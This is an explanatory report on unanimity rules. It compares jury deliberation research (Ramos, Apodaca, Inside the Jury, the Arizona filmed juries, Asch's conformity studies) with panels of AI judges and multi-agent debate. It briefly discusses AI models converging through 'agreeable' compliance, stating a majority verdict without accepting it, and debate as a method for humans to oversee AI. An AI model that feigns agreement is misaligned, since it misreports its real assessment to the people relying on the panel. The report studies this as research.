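# Unanimity rules and dissent in panels of jurors and AI models

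## What does it mean to require a unanimous verdict?

A unanimity rule allows a panel to reach a verdict only when every member agrees. English courts settled on such a rule for juries in the fourteenth century, and American courts still require it for a jury to convict someone of a serious crime. Engineers who ask several AI models to judge the same piece of work, or to debate a question, now have to decide whether to require unanimity too. Supporters expect the rule to make a panel argue properly, while critics expect it to make the last few dissenters give in.

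In a judge panel, several AI models each give a verdict on the same item, and some procedure combines the verdicts into one decision. For example, seven models might each read a computer program and say whether it is correct, with five saying yes and two saying no. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) ran a similar panel, in which seven language models from seven providers marked 600 programs as correct or incorrect.

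The designer has to decide how to handle the two votes against the program. Under a majority vote, the program passes and its users never learn of the objection. The designer could instead show the models one another's verdicts and reasons and have them continue deliberating until all seven agree. A third option is to report the split, so that a programmer or a further test checks the program before anyone relies on it.

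The choice between requiring unanimity and reporting a split matters most when the two dissenters on a panel of seven are a correct minority, meaning that they are outvoted but their verdict is right. Discussion might spread what they noticed to the rest of the panel, or it might silence them. A reported split records their disagreement, but somebody else must then decide whether to override the majority, which means replacing its decision with another, such as the minority's answer. That person needs a reason to think the majority is wrong, and two votes out of seven may be a weak one.

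The margin of a vote is the difference between the number of votes on the two sides. If *s* of the seven models say yes, the margin is |2*s* − 7|, which is 1 for a four-to-three split, 3 for five to two, and 7 when all agree. A vote is pivotal if changing it alone would change the panel's decision. Under simple majority voting, no vote is pivotal in a five-to-two split, but each of the four majority votes is pivotal in a four-to-three split. Before any of Shu's models had seen another's answer, they split four to three on 98 of the 600 programs and agreed unanimously on a quarter of the 600.

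Which votes are pivotal also depends on the decision rule, which sets how many members must agree for the panel to reach a verdict. Suppose five of seven members vote yes. If the rule requires five votes, each yes vote is pivotal, because losing one would leave the panel without a verdict. If it requires all seven, no single vote is pivotal, because both dissenters would have to change their votes to produce a verdict.

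### A threshold, a stopping rule and a result

People use the word "unanimity" for three things, and an argument about one of them often fails for the others.

Requiring a unanimous verdict sometimes means setting a threshold for counting votes. All twelve jurors must vote the same way, whereas a quorum rule would accept a stated number short of all, such as 10 of 12 or 6 of 8. Applying the threshold requires no discussion, since twelve people could mail in their ballots and a clerk could reject any result short of twelve to nothing. A higher threshold makes a hung panel, one that ends without the required agreement, more likely. The Condorcet theorem, the classic mathematical case for majority voting, also treats votes as separate ballots.

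When a panel deliberates, the number of votes required for a verdict also determines when deliberation may stop. Ten jurors who agree under a 10-of-12 rule can announce a verdict while the other two are still objecting, but under a unanimity rule they need those two. A single holdout, a member who still disagrees when most of the panel has settled on a verdict, can then block the decision, so the majority has to answer the objection or pressure the person who raises it. Most of the dispute about juries is over this stopping rule, which arithmetic alone will not settle.

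A panel can also reach unanimity without being required to. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) had copies of ChatGPT discuss problems over several rounds. The procedure did not guarantee agreement, but the copies almost always converged on a single answer. The researchers described the models as relatively "agreeable" and suspected that this was a result of training on instructions and human feedback.

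Unanimity of this last kind is an observation that needs explaining before it counts as evidence. A member who joined the majority may have come to accept its verdict (persuasion) or may be stating it without accepting it (compliance), and the tally is the same in both cases. Agreement before any discussion is not conclusive either, because panel members may tend to be wrong on the same items. This error correlation can make seven matching verdicts much weaker evidence than seven independent opinions.

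### Debate among equals and debate before a judge

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, separate two procedures that share the name of AI debate.

In this report, multi-agent debate means that several models answer a question and then revise their answers over one or more rounds. Each model starts with a blind vote, a verdict it gives before seeing any other model's. Papers on AI debate call this round 0. In each later round, every model receives the question again, along with its own last response and the others' answers and reasons, and writes a new response. A flip is a change of verdict between two rounds.

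Du and colleagues give an example in which copies of a model count the gems in a treasure chest. The chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy first answers 225 and another answers 595. After reading the second copy's work, the first corrects the number of rubies to 140 but miscounts the emeralds and answers 560. A round later it accepts 595, which is right. The first copy changed its answer after reading a sound argument, but the two would also have agreed if the second copy's arithmetic had been wrong and the first had adopted its answer.

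After the last round, Wynn and colleagues take a majority vote on the final answers, which Shu describes as the standard recipe. The usual form of multi-agent debate therefore has no unanimity rule. It does invite agreement, because each model is prompted to use the others' reasoning as advice and then give an updated answer.

In the older form of debate, two models argue against each other before a judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* as a way for people to supervise systems that can do things people cannot easily check. Both models see a question, state their answers, and take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and one side's win is the other's loss. In their example, one debater recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali. The first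 objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge need not have thought of passports, because each debater has a reason to bring up whatever hurts the other's case. The scheme depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues left the question of where that holds to experiments.

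When models debate as equals, one that changes its answer after reading a better argument has done what the designer hoped, but a debater that abandons its answer in Irving and colleagues' game has lost. The competition gives each side a reason to keep objecting, so a unanimity rule is relevant there only when several judges, human or AI, hear the same debate and must reach one verdict.

Both forms appear in current work, much of it on using models to grade other models' output. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) covers both a jury of different models and a framework in which several agents built on a single model debate the grade. In *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026), a Georgia Tech group used leading models to judge debating systems. The judges often agreed strongly, but the group attributed part of that agreement to shared model family and training text, the most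 obvious source of correlated errors.

Researchers have used opposed debaters on contentious questions. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) has two copies of a model argue opposite sides for three rounds while a third copy picks a winner or declares a tie. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), a model judge assessed claims about Covid and climate after hearing either a single adviser or two debaters. The judge's accuracy fell sharply when a lone adviser argued the wrong side, and its performance was steadier with two debaters. Opposed debaters may next be used in law. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) starts from proposals to use models as legal assistants and even as decision-makers, and tests how they respond to the arguments of opposing parties. That work is about how a model responds to advocates, whereas judges on a panel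 also put pressure on one another.

### The rule in American courts

English law required jurors to be unanimous by the second half of the fourteenth century. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020) cites a 1367 case in which a verdict from eleven jurors counted as no verdict. The rule's origin is less clear. Justice Byron White collected four theories in a footnote to the Court's decision in *Apodaca v. Oregon* (1972). One theory is that unanimity made up for the lack of other protections for the accused. A second is that it was left over from an older form of trial, in which a court kept adding sworn supporters until one party had twelve on its side. A third is that jurors in the minority risked punishment for perjury, because early jurors knew the facts of a case personally and people assumed that only one account could be correct. The fourth traces the rule to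 a medieval idea of consent, under which a bare majority could not bind a community. Most people now defend the rule for its effect on the quality of discussion, which has little to do with any of these theories.

In *Apodaca* and its companion case, *Johnson v. Louisiana* (1972), the US Supreme Court considered whether states could convict defendants without a unanimous jury. Oregon juries had convicted three defendants by votes of 11–1, 11–1 and 10–2, and a Louisiana jury had convicted Johnson of robbery by 9–3. The Court upheld all four convictions. Four justices read the Sixth Amendment, which guarantees jury trial in criminal cases, as not requiring unanimity. Four others thought it required unanimity in both state and federal courts. Justice Lewis Powell, who cast the deciding vote, thought it required unanimity in federal trials but left states free to choose.

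The justices made opposing predictions about what jurors do once they have enough votes for a verdict. White, writing for the majority in *Johnson*, expected them to keep listening. He wrote that jurors who know their power over a defendant's liberty would not simply cut off an argument for acquittal, and would outvote a minority only when "reasoned discussion has ceased to have persuasive effect". In his view, a dissenter with a good argument would get an answer or win others over.

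Justice William O. Douglas argued in dissent that once ten jurors agree in Oregon, nothing obliges them to hear the other two. He expected "polite and academic conversation" to replace the harder argument that unanimity forces on a jury, and noted that Apodaca's jury had taken only 41 minutes. Justice William Brennan added that jurors often start deliberating with strong opinions, so when a verdict need not be unanimous, whether the minority is heard depends on "majority grace".

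Diamond, Rose and Murphy (2005) note in *Revisiting the Unanimity Requirement* that justices on both sides relied on a single study, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel's *The American Jury* (1966). Powell cited its figures for hung juries, 5.6 per cent of cases under a unanimity rule and just over 3 per cent without one, a small difference. Douglas cited its finding that the minority eventually wins over an initial majority in roughly one case in ten, and argued that a quorum rule would eliminate those reversals. The one-in-ten figure probably overstates the loss. Under Louisiana's nine-vote rule, four dissenters could still block a verdict, so only reversals that began with three or fewer were at risk.

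The justices also disagreed about what the holdouts' votes mean. White argued that three votes to acquit did not show that the state had failed to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. If they did, he said, a hung jury should lead to an acquittal, but it leads only to a new trial. Justice Thurgood Marshall replied that three jurors who doubt after hearing all the evidence are quite different from three jurors who were never there, because the prosecutor has tried to convince them and failed. The justices were also divided over compromise among jurors. Powell complained that unanimity often yields "agreement by none and compromise by all", while Douglas thought it healthy that a minority's doubts could reduce a conviction to a lesser offence.

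In *Ramos* the Court reversed its earlier position and held that the Sixth Amendment requires a unanimous verdict to convict anyone of a serious offence, in state courts as well as federal ones. A Louisiana jury had convicted Evangelisto Ramos by 10–2, and the trial court had sentenced him to life without parole. Forty-eight states and the federal courts would have treated the same vote as a hung jury. Justice Neil Gorsuch traced Louisiana's rule to an 1898 convention whose declared aim was white supremacy, and Oregon's 1930s rule to the rise of the Ku Klux Klan and efforts to weaken the influence of minorities on juries.

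*Ramos* left open which of the 1972 predictions was correct. Gorsuch mentioned studies suggesting that unanimity makes deliberation more thorough, but he based the ruling on what "jury trial" meant when the states ratified the amendment, and he refused to weigh an old right against "social statistics". He also asked who can say whether a given hung jury is a waste or a jury doing its job. Quorum rules have a long history in civil trials. When Diamond and colleagues counted in 2005, only eighteen states required unanimity from civil juries, and Arizona accepted verdicts backed by six of eight jurors.

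### Verdicts with and without an answer key

Gorsuch's question is hard to answer because the right verdict in a real trial is almost never known. UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025) describes an October 2025 mock trial in which ChatGPT, Claude and Grok deliberated as jurors on a robbery charge, in a case modelled on a real one from North Carolina. Nordstrom's *The future of automated justice* reports that the models changed their opinions in response to one another and converged on "not guilty" after 13 minutes. In the real case, the judge had convicted and an appeals court upheld the conviction, according to the magazine of the UNC School of Law. The right verdict in this case is unknown too, so the record doesn't show whether the models corrected the judge or missed something the judge saw.

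Jury researchers therefore study what they can observe. Diamond and colleagues analysed videotapes of 50 real civil juries in Arizona and asked the jurors how thorough and open-minded their juries had been. Such evidence bears directly on whether majorities listen, but only indirectly on whether they reach the right result.

Researchers can give AI panels questions that have known answers. Shu ran each of 600 programs against an extended set of tests and treated the results as the truth. By that standard, the majority of the blind votes was right on 82.2 per cent of the programs. No court system can produce such a figure for its juries. The test results also show which vote changes went from wrong to right and which split panels had a correct minority.

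Scoring a panel against an answer key limits the choice of subject to tasks such as programs with test suites, school arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. People often want a panel for questions that have no key, and evaluators may be tempted to treat agreement among the judges as a measure of accuracy. *DS@GT ARC at Touché*, a paper from a Georgia Tech group, could compare the two because the competition the group entered had official scores. Its estimates of accuracy from consensus did not reliably match those scores. The gap was widest on Quality, the criterion in the scheme of conversational rules the group used that concerns whether a speaker tells the truth.

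## Do juries deliberate better when all must agree?

Juries that must be unanimous deliberate longer than juries that need only a set majority, and they tend to vote later. Their members also usually rate the discussion more highly afterwards. It is less clear that they cover more of the evidence, and there is very little evidence that they reach better verdicts. Most of the research uses mock juries, in which volunteers see or read about the same trial and deliberate under different decision rules. Researchers began running many of these experiments after the Supreme Court's 1972 decisions, because the justices had made opposite predictions about jurors with almost no data.

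### The first experiments

James Davis and colleagues (1975) ran mock juries of six and twelve people, requiring some to reach a unanimous verdict and others a two-thirds majority. The two-thirds juries finished sooner and took fewer polls. Charlan Nemeth (1977) also found that juries deliberated for less time and hung less often when they did not have to be unanimous. Michael Saks (1977) varied jury size and decision rule, and he too found fewer hung juries under a quorum rule.

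Devine, Clayton and colleagues (2001), in *Jury Decision Making*, reviewed eleven such studies and judged that the decision rule has small but real effects. They suspected that the rule matters only when the evidence is neither very weak nor very strong. Several of the studies found little or no effect, but these had obvious weaknesses. In Davis's 1975 experiment, for example, the verdicts hardly varied from jury to jury, so the rule had little chance to change them.

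Some of these results follow from the number of votes required. A jury that needs only ten votes for a verdict will hang less often and finish sooner, even if its members say what they would have said under a unanimity rule. To show that a rule changes how jurors deliberate, researchers have to look at what jurors say and when they vote. In one experiment that Devine and colleagues tabulate, jurors showed more emotion, disagreed more and shared more information under a unanimity rule.

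### Sixty-nine juries and one murder trial

For *Inside the Jury* (1983), Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington recruited volunteers from the jury pools of three Massachusetts counties and showed 69 juries the same filmed re-enactment of a real murder trial. A judge told a third of the juries that all twelve members had to agree, a third that ten were enough, and a third that eight were enough. Before deliberating, each juror privately wrote down a preferred verdict. A camera recorded the discussion, and assistants coded who spoke, what evidence they cited and when they voted.

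The defendant, Frank Johnson, had stabbed Alan Caldwell to death outside a bar. The two had quarrelled there that afternoon, and Caldwell had threatened Johnson with a razor. Johnson came back in the evening with a friend and a knife. A police officer testified that Caldwell struck Johnson and that Johnson then stabbed downward into his chest. Johnson testified that Caldwell punched him, drew the razor and ran into the knife. The medical examiner had found the razor closed in Caldwell's back pocket.

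Jurors could choose among four verdicts. First-degree murder required premeditation and malice, second-degree murder required only malice, and manslaughter covered a killing without malice, such as one in the heat of a fight. They could acquit if they accepted that Johnson had defended himself reasonably. The results below come from *Understanding the Jury with the Help of Social Science* (Saltzburg, 1985), a law professor's long and mostly admiring review of the book.

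| Votes needed | Juries convicting of first-degree murder | Of second-degree murder | Of manslaughter | Juries acquitting | Hung juries | Average length of deliberation | Average number of holdouts at a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 0 | 13 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 138 minutes | 0 |
| 10 of 12 | 5 | 13 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 103 minutes | 1.6 |
| 8 of 12 | 1 | 13 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 75 minutes | 2.9 |

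Hastie and his colleagues distinguished two styles of deliberation. A verdict-driven jury votes early and in public, and its members then argue for the verdict they voted for and cite evidence that supports it. An evidence-driven jury delays voting while its members try to agree on what happened, then considers which verdict fits that account. Juries under a quorum rule were more likely to take a first ballot within ten minutes and to deliberate in the verdict-driven style, though Hastie and his colleagues called them only "slightly likelier" to do so.

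Members of small factions were also less likely to speak when the jury could reach a verdict without them, and large factions gained members faster. Once a jury under a quorum rule had enough votes, it often stopped deliberating, according to *Are Hung Juries A Problem?* (Hannaford-Agor, Hans and colleagues, 2002), a report for the National Center for State Courts. This is close to what Justice Douglas predicted. The lost discussion could matter, because juries under the unanimity rule sometimes changed their verdict in the last stages of deliberation. Across all three rules, 13 of the 69 juries did not reach the verdict that the largest group had favoured at the start, and only four of those 13 were hung.

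Hastie and his colleagues also argued that unanimity made verdicts more accurate. Legal experts had told them that second-degree murder was the right verdict and first-degree murder too harsh, and only juries that did not need unanimity convicted Johnson of first-degree murder. The comparison is not quite fair, because chance had given the 10-of-12 juries more members who favoured first-degree murder before anyone spoke (28 per cent, against 21 per cent under the unanimity rule). To address this, the researchers compared juries that began with four to six such members. None of the five under the unanimity rule convicted of first-degree murder, while four of the ten under the 10-of-12 rule did.

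That answer is weaker than it looks. If the rule made no difference and four of the fifteen juries were going to convict of first-degree murder anyway, all four would be among the ten quorum juries by chance about 15 per cent of the time.

Saltzburg's more basic objection was that nobody knows the right verdict. Johnson knew about the razor, armed himself, went back to the bar and walked outside with Caldwell, so a reasonable jury could find the killing premeditated. It could also acquit him, because Caldwell had just punched him and had pulled a razor on him hours earlier. The jury in the real case had convicted him of second-degree murder, and the experts may have expected that verdict because juries often return it in such cases. But real juries have to be unanimous, and second-degree murder is an obvious compromise between jurors who want a harsher verdict and those who want a milder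 one. Counting it as correct therefore favours the unanimity rule.

Saltzburg also doubted the findings on deliberation. Most of the mock jurors had served before, so they knew that juries normally have to be unanimous, and nobody told them why theirs didn't have to be. They may have assumed that the researchers wanted them to stop at ten votes or eight. Saltzburg would have told them not to stop just because they had reached the required number, and to hear out everyone on both sides first. Since no jury received that instruction, the experiment can't separate the effect of the quorum rule from the effect of leaving it unexplained.

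Jurors under a quorum rule gave lower ratings than those who had to be unanimous, both for how thorough the discussion had been and for how open-minded the others were. Yet jurors on the 10-of-12 juries were the most confident in their verdict, and even the holdouts there were more confident in it than jurors on unanimous juries were. Devine and colleagues report the opposite tendency for confidence, so neither rule probably has a reliable effect on it.

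### Longer discussions in Scotland

A more recent experiment allows a partial check. Scottish criminal juries have had fifteen members and reached verdicts by simple majority, and the government wanted to know what difference this made. The Scottish Government's *Scottish jury research*, the largest mock-jury study in the UK when it appeared, had 863 people deliberate on 64 juries. Half the juries watched a rape trial and half an assault trial. Half could decide by simple majority, while the rest had to try for unanimity but could return a verdict if 10 of 12 or 13 of 15 jurors agreed. The study therefore compares a supermajority rule with a simple majority rule.

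Juries under the stricter rule took longer, 54 minutes on average against 37. The researchers coded which parts of the evidence each jury discussed and found no significant difference in the number of points raised. They also found no difference in how often jurors discussed the legal tests or corrected one another's mistakes about the law. The Scottish Government examined the ten longest deliberations under the stricter rule to see why they took so long, and found no clear pattern. Some were disorganised, some were deadlocked between two camps from the start, and in others jurors gradually changed position until they reached a verdict.

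This is the best evidence against the claim that unanimity makes juries more thorough, but it isn't decisive, because counting topics doesn't measure how well a jury discussed each one. A jury that mentions a witness once would get the same score as one that argues about her for ten minutes.

Under the stricter rule, 92 per cent of jurors felt fully involved in the decision, compared with 86 per cent under a simple majority. They also rated their own influence higher, at 4.5 on a scale of 1 to 7, compared with 4.1. Observers, however, saw no significant difference in how much jurors contributed. *Inside the Jury* had a similar result, according to the Scottish Government. Its jurors took part about equally often under each rule, but quorum juries finished sooner, so more of their members said very little.

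The rule had a larger effect on what jurors believed, or at least on what they wrote afterwards. Before deliberating, about a third of jurors in each group thought the verdict should be guilty. Afterwards, 32 per cent thought so under simple majority, compared with 20 per cent under unanimity. Most juries had begun with a majority for acquittal, so jurors in the minority were moving towards the majority when the jury needed their votes. The Scottish Government asks whether these jurors had been convinced or had shifted so that the jury could finish, but the questionnaires do not show which.

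Of the 25 juries under the stricter rule that began with a majority for acquittal, 24 acquitted and one hung. Of the six that began with a majority for guilty, one convicted and five hung. A unanimity rule may therefore protect holdouts for acquittal more than holdouts for conviction, though six juries are very few to go on. The trials were also designed to be close, and no jury had more than 90 minutes to deliberate. Lorimer reports in *Mock jury research should not be the basis for reform* that the legal group JUSTICE Scotland thought the research interesting but no basis for changing any of the features it tested.

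### Fifty real juries in Arizona

Real jurors might hear out a dissenter even when they do not need the vote, because their verdict, unlike a mock jury's, has consequences. The Arizona Supreme Court let Diamond and colleagues film 50 civil juries deliberating between 1998 and 2001, mainly to evaluate a separate reform. That reform allowed jurors to discuss a case during breaks in the trial. About half the cases involved motor accidents, and the damages ranged from $1,000 to $2.8 million.

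Each jury had eight members and needed six votes for a verdict. Thirty-three juries were unanimous on every claim, one hung, and 16 reached a verdict despite at least one holdout. Diamond and colleagues count 31 holdouts on those 16 juries, although their breakdown by case adds up to only 27.

Some of these juries behaved as Justice White had expected. In one, seven members had agreed on a modest award for a plaintiff with earlier injuries, and the eighth wanted a much larger one. The seven knew they could reach a verdict without her but kept trying to convince her, and they applauded when she accepted their figure. On another jury, two members who never signed the verdict had argued at length about whether prompt treatment would have helped the plaintiff, well before anyone called a vote or mentioned the quorum.

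Other juries used the quorum to end an argument. In a car accident case, most jurors blamed both drivers in an early vote, while one blamed only the plaintiff. When the bailiff brought supplies, the foreperson asked whether the dissenter had to stay, and the bailiff said yes. The foreperson then told him, "no offense, but we are going to ignore you." After that, the dissenter spoke only occasionally and took no further part in dividing the blame or setting the damages. His argument still had some effect, as another juror pointed to him when explaining that she, too, was inclined to blame the plaintiff.

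In 37 of the 50 cases, someone mentioned the required number of votes before the jury reached a verdict, and in 12 cases this happened within the first ten minutes. These early mentions occurred in 6 of the 16 juries that ended with holdouts and 6 of the 33 that ended unanimous, so the rate was about twice as high among the divided juries. Diamond and colleagues suggest that thinking about the quorum early may have weakened the effort to resolve disagreement. With so few juries, though, the gap could easily be due to chance. Jurors who already sense a disagreement also have more reason to bring up the quorum.

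Individual cases show more clearly what a quorum can cut off. One jury had to decide whether a property owner was liable for a dangerous spot where the plaintiff had been hurt. Most members thought he was not, because he had not believed it was dangerous. The holdout said, correctly under the judge's instruction, that the owner's belief was irrelevant if the spot really was dangerous. The jury stopped discussing the instruction once a vote showed enough support for the owner. Under a unanimity rule, somebody might have asked the judge what it meant.

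A second jury had begun signing a verdict against a plaintiff when one juror asked the lone holdout to explain. The holdout explained that medical evidence showed some injury straight after the accident. Two jurors seemed to agree that a small award would be reasonable, but a third pointed out that they were already signing. The judge would also have awarded damages.

Arizona's verdict form also affected how much disagreement was recorded. The foreperson signs alone when a jury is unanimous, but otherwise every juror in the majority must sign. One foreperson who disagreed with the verdict still signed for the whole group, explaining that they needed only six votes. On another jury, two members who had been willing to sign chose not to once they realised the verdict did not depend on them. So although a quorum rule allows dissent to show, the official tally records it imperfectly.

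#### Who the holdouts were

Diamond and colleagues found no sign that holdouts were the eccentrics or troublemakers that people who favour quorum rules often picture. Holdouts did not differ significantly from other jurors in gender, race, age, education or occupation. They spoke about as much, and were as likely to have served before and to be forepersons. None of them defended a position by misremembering the evidence or misunderstanding the law. They disagreed with the majority about which witness to believe, what had caused an injury, how bad it was, or what counted as reasonable behaviour. As a group, they did not lean towards either party. Holdouts favoured the defence more than the verdict did in 6 cases, and the plaintiff more in 6.5 cases (two cases with two plaintiffs each count as halves).

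While each jury deliberated, the judge wrote down how he or she would have decided the case. Among the fourteen divided juries where a comparison was possible, the judge agreed with the majority in eight and with the holdouts in six, though in one of those six the judge agreed with the holdouts about only one of two plaintiffs. When the jury was unanimous, the judge agreed with it about 80 per cent of the time.

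Judges agreed with the minority in six of the fourteen cases, which is good evidence that holdouts are often reasonable but doesn't show that they were right. Judges can be wrong, and they would probably also disagree with each other about a case that divides a jury. Diamond and colleagues accept that they cannot tell who was right in any of these cases. But if holdouts are often reasonable, that is probably enough reason to hear them out.

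#### How far the Arizona evidence goes

After the trial, jurors rated their deliberations from 1 to 7.

| | Holdouts | Majority jurors on divided juries | Jurors on unanimous juries |
|---|---|---|---|
| My own influence | 3.4 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Open-mindedness of the others | 4.4 | 5.1 | 6.0 |
| How thoroughly the jury considered everyone's views | 4.9 | 5.8 | 6.2 |

Jurors who lost the vote were unsurprisingly less happy. The majority jurors are more interesting because they had won, yet still considered their juries less thorough than members of unanimous juries considered theirs. Diamond and colleagues considered whether the divided juries had harder cases. Jurors in all three groups gave similar ratings for how close the case was and how easy the evidence was to follow, so the researchers concluded that the difference probably lay in the deliberation.

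That conclusion has a serious gap, because every jury in the study needed only six of eight votes. The 33 unanimous juries could have stopped at six but happened to agree. Comparing them with the divided juries shows how jurors feel when they agree, but not what would have happened if the court had required all eight votes. Jurors may well see colleagues who agree with them as more open-minded. The deliberation times also give no evidence that the divided juries rushed, since both groups deliberated for a little over five minutes per hour of trial.

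The sample was also selective. Nearly all jurors agreed to take part, but lawyers and their clients often refused, and the researchers filmed only 22 per cent of otherwise eligible trials. The mix of case types closely matched the county's usual mix, which is somewhat reassuring. The cameras may have made jurors more polite, although they did not stop one foreperson from announcing that he or she would ignore a colleague.

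The Arizona study and *Inside the Jury* are more convincing together because they have different weaknesses. *Inside the Jury* assigned the decision rules at random, but its jurors had no real case to decide, while the Arizona jurors decided real cases under a single rule. In both studies, members of juries that reached a verdict despite holdouts gave lower ratings for thoroughness and open-mindedness, and some juries stopped listening once they had enough votes. This is fair evidence that some majorities stop deliberating early when a quorum rule lets them, but it doesn't prove that unanimity produces better verdicts.

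### The price in hung juries

In 49 American states, the jury in a serious criminal case must be unanimous to acquit as well as to convict (Povilonis, 2026), so holdouts on either side can cause a hung jury. A hung jury uses up a trial without a verdict and leaves the defendant and any victim waiting.

Hannaford-Agor and colleagues gathered the fullest figures on how often juries hang. In 30 state courts, mostly in the late 1990s, an average of 6.2 per cent of felony juries hung. In federal criminal trials from 1980 to 1997, the average was 2.5 per cent. The rate was 0.1 per cent in Pierce County, Washington, and 14.8 per cent in Los Angeles County. All these courts required unanimity, so the decision rule cannot explain the differences among them.

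Part of the variation comes from how courts count hung juries. Some courts record a hung jury when jurors deadlock on even one charge, and others only when they deadlock on the most serious charge or on all of them. The researchers studied 382 trials in detail in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, DC. Forty-six of those juries hung on at least one charge, but only 27 hung on every charge.

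They surveyed the judges, lawyers and jurors in these trials to find out why some juries hung. Weak evidence was the most common main reason. In drug cases, jurors more often disagreed about whether to believe the police. Jurors on hung juries found the case more complex, reported more conflict, and more often said that one or two people had dominated the discussion. Some also thought the law itself was unfair, which played a part in about a quarter of the hung cases but was the only reason in three of them. Race and other demographic characteristics did not predict a hung jury.

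Most hung juries were evenly or almost evenly split on their first vote. They also voted earlier than other juries. Hastie and his colleagues also found that verdict-driven juries, which vote early, were more likely to deadlock. An early vote may harden positions, or jurors may vote early because they already disagree. If early votes do harden positions, a court could reduce deadlock without changing the decision rule by advising jurors to discuss the evidence before they vote.

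A 10-of-12 quorum rule would resolve fewer than half of these cases, because only 42 per cent of the hung juries ended with one or two holdouts. The other 58 per cent had at least three and would still have hung. From these shares, Diamond and colleagues estimate that the rule would reduce the average hung-jury rate from 6.2 to 3.6 per cent. In an older Californian study that Hannaford-Agor and colleagues cite, only a third of hung cases went to a second trial, while prosecutors dropped 26 per cent and 41 per cent ended in a plea agreement. On these figures, a quorum rule would prevent fewer than one retrial for every hundred jury trials.

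#### Louisiana changes its rule

Louisiana tested the estimate in practice when its voters approved a unanimity requirement in 2018. Some district attorneys warned that there would be many more hung juries. According to a summary by the National Criminal Justice Association (NCJA), reporters at *The Times-Picayune/The New Orleans Advocate* later found that juries had hung in 4.6 per cent of nearly 2,000 cases between 2011 and 2016, under the old rule. Under the new rule, they found that 24 of 542 juries (4.4 per cent) in seven of the busiest districts failed to agree on at least one charge.

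With only 542 trials, the true rate could be from about 3 to 6 per cent, so a small increase is possible but a large one is unlikely. Under the old rule, a jury could hang only with at least three holdouts. If such juries had made up 58 per cent of potential deadlocks, as in the four courts above, unanimity should have raised Louisiana's rate to about 8 per cent.

The comparison has some weaknesses. The Supreme Court of Louisiana (2025) explains that at first, whether the new requirement applied depended on the date of the offence. It covered every case only after *Ramos* in 2020. If the reporters' count includes trials from the first 16 months, some of those juries probably still needed only ten votes. The cases that reached a jury may have changed too. Prosecutors and defence lawyers told the reporters that they now chose juries more cautiously and sometimes negotiated pleas more fully.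 They also described longer deliberations and perhaps more compromise verdicts, in which a jury that cannot agree on the most serious charge convicts on a lesser one.

Dissent had been common under the old rule. The newspaper had earlier examined about 3,000 felony trials and found 993 convictions by twelve-member juries for which it could document the votes, according to Biz New Orleans' *An Odd Louisiana Law Discriminates And Drives Incarceration*. At least one juror had objected in 40 per cent of convictions, WHYY's *The Supreme Court outlawed split juries, but hundreds remain in prison anyway* reports. Ten jurors convicted Evangelisto Ramos in 2016 over two dissents. At a later second trial, a new jury unanimously acquitted him, according to Snowden (2026). The two verdicts do not show which jury was right, but under the old rule the first would have been final.

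Civil juries show a similar gap between how often jurors dissent and how often juries hang. Under quorum rules, a third of the Arizona juries ended with a holdout, and Diamond and colleagues cite rates of 34 per cent in Ohio and 57 per cent in Kentucky. In Delaware, where all twelve civil jurors must agree, only 2.7 per cent of juries hung. The cases and courts differ, but probably not so much that Delaware's jurors simply agree from the start. When a verdict needs every vote, most would-be holdouts evidently end up voting for one the others can accept, but the hung-jury rate doesn't measure how many of them believe it is right.

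## Do outnumbered jurors change their minds or give in?

Some outnumbered jurors change their minds and others give in, but nobody can tell which from the vote count. In a survey of almost 3,500 jurors in felony trials, about one in ten would have decided the case differently alone, and three-quarters of those still voted with the rest of their jury. Some of those who did so had probably come to agree by the end, while others had not.

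### Two kinds of influence

Other people's opinions can change what someone says for two reasons. Psychologists still use the names Deutsch and Gerard gave them in 1955 in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*. Informational influence means accepting what others say as evidence about reality. Normative influence means conforming to what others expect, for example to avoid ridicule. A juror can face both. If she learns that eleven others heard a witness differently, she has some reason to doubt her own memory, and she also knows they are waiting for her to agree.

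According to OpenTextBC's *Chapter 6. Influencing and Conforming*, informational influence normally ends in persuasion, whereas normative influence may produce only compliance. The two usually occur together, so it is hard to tell which one changed a particular vote.

Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, showed how much a majority can influence people's answers without any argument. He placed each of 123 students in a group of about eight and had everyone say aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The others in the group were working for him and all gave the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 trials. People doing this task alone make mistakes less than 1 per cent of the time. Asch's students went along with the wrong answer 36.8 per cent of the time, although about a quarter of them never did.

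Students made errors on 3.6 per cent of these trials against one opponent, 13.6 per cent against two and 31.8 per cent against three, and larger majorities added little. But a single ally who gave the right answer cut errors to a quarter of their usual level. Even a dissenter who chose a line that was further off than the majority's reduced the students' errors to 9 per cent.

In one version of the experiment, the ally answered correctly for six trials and then joined the majority, after which the students conformed about as often as if they had never had an ally. Errors rose less when the ally instead left for an appointment with the dean. If juries work similarly, a juror outvoted 11–1 is in a much weaker position than one outvoted 10–2, and if one of two holdouts switches, the other may soon follow.

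When Asch interviewed the students afterwards, some who had yielded said they had decided the others were right. Others had gone along so as not to "spoil your results". Some students who never yielded also came to think the majority was correct, but kept dissenting because they felt obliged to report what they saw. Dissent, like agreement, can therefore misrepresent what a person privately believes. Later repetitions of the experiment still found considerable conformity, though somewhat less in North America than in the 1950s, according to Macmillan's *14.2 Effects of Others’ Examples and Opinions*.

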